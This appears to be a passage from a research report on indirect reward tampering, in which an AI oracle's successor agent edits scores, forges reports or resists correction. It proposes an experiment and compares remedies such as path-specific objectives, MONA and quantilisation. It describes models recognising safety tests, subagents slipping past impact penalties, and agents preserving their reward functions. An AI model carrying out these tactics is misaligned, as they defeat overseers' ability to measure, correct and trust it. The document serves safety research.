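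A successor without such access could still mislead the scorer, as in this hypothetical example, which is based on the definition of input tampering and not on the study's results. Suppose an automated researcher found training data that taught a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. The benchmark would then receive false information about how the model usually behaves, and the researcher would get a high score. The withheld benchmarks are evidence against a trick that works only on the target benchmarks, but a model that could recognise tests in general would pass the withheld ones too. This is plausible for current models, since METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

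### An experiment that would join the links

No study published by early October 2026 appears to demonstrate all these steps together. People have trained hidden loyalties into models, and models have passed traits to other models through unrelated data, but in neither case did an AI earn reward because a successor it designed interfered with the scoring. The experiment proposed below, which does not appear in any of the works named here, would test for that directly.

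1. A designing model writes a complete specification for an agent, including its instructions and training data. It has no tools and can take no other action.
2. An automated system builds the agent and gives it a short task, such as cleaning a dataset, in an isolated environment. The agent's own instructions and training don't mention the designer or its score.
3. A program checks the result, gives it a score from 0 to 10 and writes the score to a file. It also stores a second copy where the agent can't reach it.
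4. The agent carries on with a further batch of work. Its ordinary permissions allow it to change the score file, although nothing in its task calls for this.
5. When the agent has finished, the program reads the file, and the number there becomes the designing model's reward.

The control differs only in that the program reads the file immediately after writing the score, before the agent resumes work, so the designer's reward is final before the agent can change the file. The designer is still scored on the agent's results, and the agent has the same opportunity to edit the file. In the main condition, the score in the file at the end minus the score in the protected copy is the observed reward minus the intended reward.

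Researchers would train several designing models in each condition and run all their designs in the same environment. They need this comparison because agents may interfere with scores for reasons unrelated to how the designing model was trained, as GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests. If agents designed under the late reading edited the file 6% of the time and those designed under the early reading did so 2% of the time, the excess would be due to the designs. It takes about 370 independent runs in each condition to detect a difference of that size with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Runs of designs from the same designing model aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher, and training only one designing model in each condition would not be enough.

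Finding no difference would be hard to interpret if the designers had never come across a tampering design during training. Running many short trials at once would make that less likely. If each trial takes two minutes and 1,000 run at once, the 167,000 designs estimated earlier for a single success would take under six hours instead of centuries. The researchers could also reward one designing model for a few tampering designs they had written themselves, to check that the set-up can detect the behaviour when it is present.

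A second version would test planning instead of trial and error. The researchers would tell one designing model whether the program reads the file early or late, and compare its designs without further training. If the model tampered through its successors only when told that the file would be read late, it would be choosing its designs for their effect on the score. The model might recognise the question as a test, so the researchers should place the information among ordinary details of the laboratory.

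Running many agents in parallel requires better isolation than OpenAI had in July. If the agents could exchange messages, one that found the editable file could tell the others about it, and the number of edits would no longer show the effect of each design.

Once the basic experiment worked, the researchers could add the step that depends on people, in which reviewers read each design before the automated system builds it. They would record the reviewers' rejection rates separately for designs that led to tampering and designs that did not, since only the difference between those rates deters tampering. The trials would still take minutes, so they could not show what reviewers would miss in an agent that runs for six months.

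## Which remedies for direct tampering still work when a successor does the tampering?

The laboratory's research agent can raise the oracle's reward by finding good electrolytes ($S$), by changing the scoring arrangements ($\Theta$), or by filing reports that misrepresent its experiments ($\Theta^O$). A good remedy would stop the oracle gaining from changes to $\Theta$ or $\Theta^O$ while still rewarding it for good electrolytes. Researchers designed the remedies below for systems that tamper directly, so applying them to the laboratory is an extension. As before, the best honest design earns 7, while a tampering design produces work worth 5 but receives a score of 10. These numbers are invented.

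### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into reward-function tampering as a design problem. In 2007 he was working on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, and his solution was to have them evaluate imagined futures with the reward function they have now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. An ordinary agent deciding at step $k$ maximises

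$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is whichever reward function will be in force at time $t$. The modified agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only a subscript has changed, but a later edit to the reward function no longer raises the sum.

In the laboratory, the oracle would predict the evidence that each design leads to and score it by the panel's guide as it stands when the oracle answers. If the research agent would overwrite a 5 with a 10, the predicted evidence is still worth 5, so the oracle picks the honest design. Talking the panel into a softer guide gains nothing either. The method removes the arrow from $\Theta$ to the reward, so it doesn't matter who changes $\Theta$ or how many people and machines come in between.

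The laboratory would need a version of the guide, such as a program or a frozen model of the panel's judgement, that it can apply to imagined evidence. It would also have to avoid later training the oracle on the number in the database, because that would strengthen whatever led to a high entry.

A convincing report of experiments that never took place still scores 10 under today's guide, just as it would under next month's, so the path $A \to B \to C \to \Theta^O \to O \to R$ is intact.

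### Agents whose goals may change

An agent that always uses its latest reward function can undo its own work. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways of planning for it.

An agent that *considers* time-inconsistency predicts that its later actions will serve a later reward function, so it has an incentive to preserve the current one. Claim 2 of the paper is that, under three assumptions, this preservation is the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function. On the grid, the agent avoids the user, who would correct its parameters, and keeps gathering rocks.

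An agent that *ignores* time-inconsistency plans as if all its later actions will follow its current reward function. Claim 3 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence that function. It has no reason to walk around the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice of whether to use this design depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or being able to change it.

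The assumptions, in the paper's order, are:

1. The reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world.
2. The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.
3. Reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time.

Claim 2 depends on all three assumptions, and Claim 3 depends on only the first and third. Each assumption could fail in the laboratory. If the panel revises its guide after reading new chemistry papers, the revision gives a later oracle information about chemistry, which breaks Assumption 2. Assumption 3 fails if the guide awards marks for a high recorded score.

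An oracle that considers time-inconsistency and one that ignores it behave alike when there is only one question, because neither has any later actions. If more questions are coming, the oracle that considers it would want its later answers to follow today's guide. It can't stop the panel from revising the guide, but a research agent it designs could use a network login to restore the old version every night. This wouldn't raise anyone's score, but Everitt and colleagues also count preventing updates to a reward function as reward tampering. Considering time-inconsistency is therefore riskier in an oracle that designs agents than in one that only answers questions about chemistry.

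Ignoring time-inconsistency removes that motive only while the reward function stays private, and a successor can easily end that privacy. Suppose the design tells the research agent to read the panel's guide each morning and work towards whatever it rewards. The guide then affects which experiments the agent runs. If the panel decides in the third month that cheap electrolytes matter more than durable ones, the agent changes course. An oracle that judges the future by the original guide expects to lose from this, so it has a reason to stop the revision even though it ignores changes in its own goals. Everitt and colleagues give a related example, in which an agent wants to change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

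The oracle could instead copy today's guide into the design. The panel's revisions would then not change the research agent's behaviour, and the reward function would be private again. But staff who change their minds would have to correct the agent as well, and the oracle expects a higher reward if the agent resists. Having the oracle plan as if its *own* future goals were fixed doesn't solve this, because the research agent is a separate system. Reviewers should therefore check how the research agent responds to correction, whichever variant the oracle uses.

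### Learning a reward function without steering it

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for changes to their reward function without resisting them. Such an agent learns its reward function from data that people provide, and its designers make sure that its actions don't affect what it can expect to learn. Armstrong and his co-authors call such a learning process uninfluenceable.

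In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats scores as evidence about what its designers intended. An oracle like this doesn't benefit from a false 10, because it can't expect a score it knows it has planted to change its view of the design's worth. Claim 4 is that, under versions of the three assumptions adapted to this case, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make it more informative.

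Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent with that goal could still forcefully interrogate its user to learn what they want. For the same reason, an oracle that will answer more questions might design a research agent that also records the panel's private meetings.

The oracle's designers also have to write a rule for interpreting scores, because the oracle never observes the intended reward and can't learn from experience how scores relate to it. One proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but a 10 typed by the research agent isn't a human choice. If the agent changes a score to 10 for its own reasons and the rule makes no allowance for this, the oracle will take the 10 as praise and propose similar designs next time, even though it had no incentive to cause the tampering.

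The other approach uses a *counterfactual reward function*, the one that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The actual agent predicts that the user would then have set the parameters to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Claim 5 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

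For the laboratory, the safe policy might be to submit a blank page. The oracle's reward would be the actual results, scored with the guide the panel would have used if the page had been blank. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this one still earns reward for what its design actually achieves. But it may ignore good corrections. Suppose the research agent starts using a toxic solvent and the panel adds a rule against it. If the page had been blank, there would have been no research agent and no such rule, so the oracle's objective doesn't include the rule.

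Both approaches can take a lot of computation. Neither prevents forgery by itself, because a function that nobody can influence still gives a high reward to false reports.

### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

One remedy for input tampering is a history-based reward function, which takes the full record of the agent's actions and observations as input. If the agent is deterministic, this record is enough to identify the policy it has followed. According to Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, this function would give reward only if the agent took one step up, stepped right and stopped. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that programming the policy directly would usually be easier than writing such a function.

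A history-based reward for an oracle can draw on only one question and one answer. To reward only a reliable design, the function would have to contain that design, and then the laboratory wouldn't need the oracle. It would be more useful to extend the history to the research agent, for example by logging every command to the robotic bench on a machine the agent can't reach. A reported experiment with no matching commands would receive no reward. The agent could still run a real experiment on the wrong sample, but forgery would take more work. History-based rewards don't help if the reward function is edited, because the original function no longer determines the reward once it has been replaced.

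Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 basing reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a summary of everything relevant it has seen, called a belief state, and a belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input. A robot that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens knows where the picture came from, so it doesn't believe it has found a diamond.

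Basing the reward on the oracle's beliefs can still work against deliberate forgery through a successor. An oracle that picks a design *because* the research agent will forge its results must expect those results to be false. It therefore expects the work to be worth 5, so its reward would also be 5. An oracle that doesn't foresee the forgery would be fooled along with the panel, but it can't have chosen the design because of the forgery.

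Reading the agent's beliefs is difficult. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. Retraining the predictive model can therefore change what the agent pursues, which brings back the guard problem. Claim 8 is that an agent that considers this time-inconsistency may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. An oracle could do so through a successor that blocks retraining. Claim 9 is that an agent that ignores the inconsistency has no instrumental goal to influence the model, if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. A research agent that can read the oracle's parameters and act on them would violate the privacy condition here too.

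Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with the variant of current-reward-function optimisation that ignores time-inconsistency. Under their assumptions, neither kind of reward tampering is then an instrumental goal. These assumptions don't require the original reward function to be good.

### Leaving out the effects that go through the scoring process

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers a more general method. It first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that a reward for that part is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The machinery that computes reward is another, because a modified reward function might no longer penalize the agent for modifying it.

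The agent then maximises only those effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part. For an action $a$ and a default action $\bar a$, its objective is in essence

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the utility of doing $a$ if the delicate part $Z$ took the values it would have had under $\bar a$.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path.

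In the laboratory, the delicate part would be the scoring arrangements and the accuracy of the reports, and the default answer could be the engineers' standard design. The oracle would estimate what its own design would earn if scoring and reporting worked as they would have under the standard design. This estimate excludes the effects of both tampering paths and keeps those of the honest path. The table shows what the oracle would expect from each design under the different objectives, assuming that tampering always succeeds and the oracle predicts this.

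| What the oracle maximises | Honest design | Design that edits the score | Design that forges reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Today's reward function, applied to reports | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Uninfluenceable reward function, applied to reports | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Belief-based reward with an editable score | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Today's reward function, applied to beliefs | 7 | 5 | 5 |
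| Path-specific objective | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Although the last two rows look equally good, the path-specific objective requires the oracle to work out what would have happened under a design that nobody built. According to the paper, experiments can't measure such effects over more than one time step, so designers would need further assumptions or a simulation, which for the laboratory would have to include the staff. The paper offers simpler substitutes, such as holding the delicate part at its present value. These need little extra computation in small simulations (all the variants added less than 15% to training time in a test with a simulated recommendation system), but they preserve any errors already present. If an earlier research agent has left the panel's guide too generous, the oracle will take advantage of it, like the agent that finds the person already in the river.

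The method also assumes that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. In the recommendation test, users' preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. The paper suggests that a reward function running on an isolated computer might well be stable. Stability is harder to rely on when there is a successor, because the successor may have its own motive to edit the score, such as winning more computing time, and the oracle's objective would not prevent this.

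### Rules that cover only the oracle's own acts

Armstrong identified a general weakness of this kind in impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world, or its own power over the world, more than it needs to. Some versions compare what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could have achieved after doing nothing. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a subagent that shares its goal but is not penalized. The subagent would keep the original agent weak, so that the original agent's measured power stays the same as if it had done nothing, and would then pursue the goal without restraint.

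The same loophole exists in some simple rules for oracles. If the laboratory denies the oracle access to the score database, or penalises every change it makes there, an oracle that only submits a design has obeyed the rule, even if the successor built from that design changes the scores. Current-reward-function optimisation and path-specific objectives avoid this because they are defined by what changes, regardless of who changes it. The laboratory could rewrite the access rule similarly, penalising the oracle for any change to the database that results from its answer, but someone would then have to trace the change back to the answer.

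The successor also doesn't automatically inherit a remedy built into the oracle's objective. The laboratory would have to ask for the remedy in the design and check that the oracle included it. An oracle whose score is out of reach has no incentive to make the research agent tamper with that score, but it may have no incentive to prevent the tampering either. Some oracles might prefer to leave the remedy out, as Armstrong warned about his decision rule for counterfactual oracles.

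### Settling the reward before anyone builds the design

These remedies all change what the oracle maximises, but a laboratory can also change when the reward arrives. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter put an AI system in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, replies and gives rewards. The system maximises reward for the current episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. The operator can therefore carry an idea outside only after the system has received all the reward it is maximising.

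If the laboratory did this, nothing the research agent did, honest or otherwise, could affect the reward for its design.

But the paper notes that the oracle might still *believe* in such a path. An advanced system could consider tricking the operator into starting a process that, after he leaves, alters the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. This is almost exactly what this report calls indirect reward tampering. As in Cohen's example of the box and the camera, ordinary experience can't rule the idea out. The paper concludes that a causal diagram without such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

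The proposed remedy is to make the system doubt theories that need a lot of memory. To predict that events outside the room will affect this episode's rewards, a theory must model the outside world during the episode. A theory in which only events in the room affect those rewards can wait until the episode is over to model the outside world. The system multiplies a theory's initial probability by a number $\beta$ below 1 for every cell of memory that the theory may use during an episode. With $\beta = 0.5$, a theory that needs 50 extra cells starts out less than a thousand-trillionth as probable as it would without the penalty for those cells.

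As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the system eventually settles on harmless theories provably approaches 1, assuming that every sufficiently accurate dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this assumption is modest. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. The guarantee covers only the long run, and nobody could run the full algorithm on a real computer.

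A laboratory without such an algorithm could make the theory false in practice by training the oracle on the panel's score before construction starts, then keeping no copy of the score that later training might use. Otherwise a research agent might alter that copy and affect the oracle's next round of training, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause this.

Scoring a design on the spot brings back the weakness that made the laboratory wait six months, since the system only has to be convincing. The hope is that operators would improve with practice. After discovering that one proposal was faulty, they could ask the system for the best argument against the next one. The panel would then learn from the research agent's results, but those results wouldn't determine the score of the agent's design. This seems workable for designs that fail visibly. It helps less when the agent produces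 convincing false reports, since the panel would learn from those too.

### Approval instead of results

MONA, the Google DeepMind method whose loan experiment showed a model steering a frozen one, allows a system to work on long projects without rewarding it for how they turn out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximises

$$r^I + r^A,$$

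where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later on. The system looks only one step ahead, so all its foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has one to influence the overseer's judgement.

In one of their experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. A separate model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model received less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both versions had the same feedback, and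 both tried the cheating strategy during training. Under MONA, easier tests brought the model no benefit at the step where it wrote them, so it didn't learn to rely on them.

An oracle that submits one design and waits already takes only one step, so the protection has to come from the other half of the method, the requirement that approval not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, and the safer ones give the system less freedom. Applied to the laboratory, they are roughly as follows.

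The panel could approve only designs that would help the panel members finish the project themselves. This is very safe, but it rules out most of what the laboratory wants from an oracle. The panel could instead predict how useful the research agent will be, without watching it work. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases.

The panel could also ask better forecasters, for example through a prediction market. Traders might bet on the score that the database will hold in six months. If some of them notice that the research agent is likely to change that score, they will bet on a 10, and the panel will approve the design without knowing why it looks so promising. A market on whether another laboratory can reproduce the results would be much safer.

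Running the agent in a simulation gives the panel some results to judge. The oracle then has no incentive to exploit anything the simulation leaves out, such as the real database, but Farquhar and colleagues think using a simulation gives up most of MONA's benefits. The laboratory's present arrangement, in which the panel waits for real results, comes last on the list and amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

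With approval, the laboratory loses designs whose merit nobody can see in advance. The paper's example comes from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in which AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such moves would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems, for which they think more monitoring is the better option. A laboratory that wants an oracle to invent new kinds of research agent would be affected more than most, because the panel has to recognise a good idea from its description.

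### Making the oracle optimise less

Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem they describe, and have concerns about all of them. The laboratory example suggests some concerns of its own, which the following paragraphs set out. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, much like direct learning, and shares its dependence on a good rule for interpreting the data. Myopia fails here if the next reward takes six months to arrive.)

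An oracle trained by imitation writes the design that a competent engineer would have written. It isn't trying to raise a score, so it has no reason to tamper, but its designs will be only about as good as the engineers'. If some of its examples came from an earlier oracle that did tamper, it may copy the tampering features without aiming for their effects.

A quantiliser takes a pool of ordinary answers, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction. Suppose the pool contains designs of the kind engineers write, and one in 10,000 would lead to tampering. If the oracle picks from the best 1%, then even if every tampering design is in that group, they make up at most

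$$\frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 1\%$$

of it. An oracle that simply maximised reward would look for exactly those designs. The limit holds however long the causal chain is, because it depends only on how common such designs are in the pool. But the risk adds up. Over 100 independent questions, the chance of at least one tampering design could be as high as 63%. The laboratory also gets nothing better than a good design by its own engineers' standards.

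A risk-averse oracle judges each design by the worst outcome it considers plausible. If it isn't sure whether its reward follows the database or the panel's real opinion, the worst case for a tampering design is a reward of 5, so it submits the honest design for 7. This works only while the oracle still thinks its reward might follow the panel's opinion, and a clerk's typing error in an old score may already have ruled that out. Another drawback is that the oracle also avoids risky honest designs, choosing one that always earns 6 over one that would earn 9 if the chemistry works and 3 if it doesn't.

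### A predictor with no reward to protect

Bengio and colleagues propose removing the motive to tamper. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions, with both expressing uncertainty. It is meant to report what is probably true, without choosing answers for their effects. In a causal diagram of such a system, no path would lead from the effects of an answer to a utility node. If training rewarded predictions that came true because people acted on them, as in the case of the company that went bankrupt, the diagram would contain such a path again.

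Even an honest predictor could lead the laboratory to build a tampering successor if the staff asked the wrong question. Suppose they collect 10,000 candidate designs, ask for the probability that each one's database entry will read 10, and build the design with the highest probability. The predictor may correctly give one design a probability near 1 because the agent built from it would enter the 10 itself. The staff's search would then have selected a design that tampers, though nobody intended it. They would do better to ask how likely an independent laboratory is to confirm that the electrolytes work.

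The laboratory could also ask a predictor how likely an agent built from a given design is to interfere with its score. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their system similarly, as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The laboratory could then keep an oracle that maximises reward and use the predictor to review its designs. But the predictor would find it as hard as the oracle would to foresee what an untried training recipe will produce.
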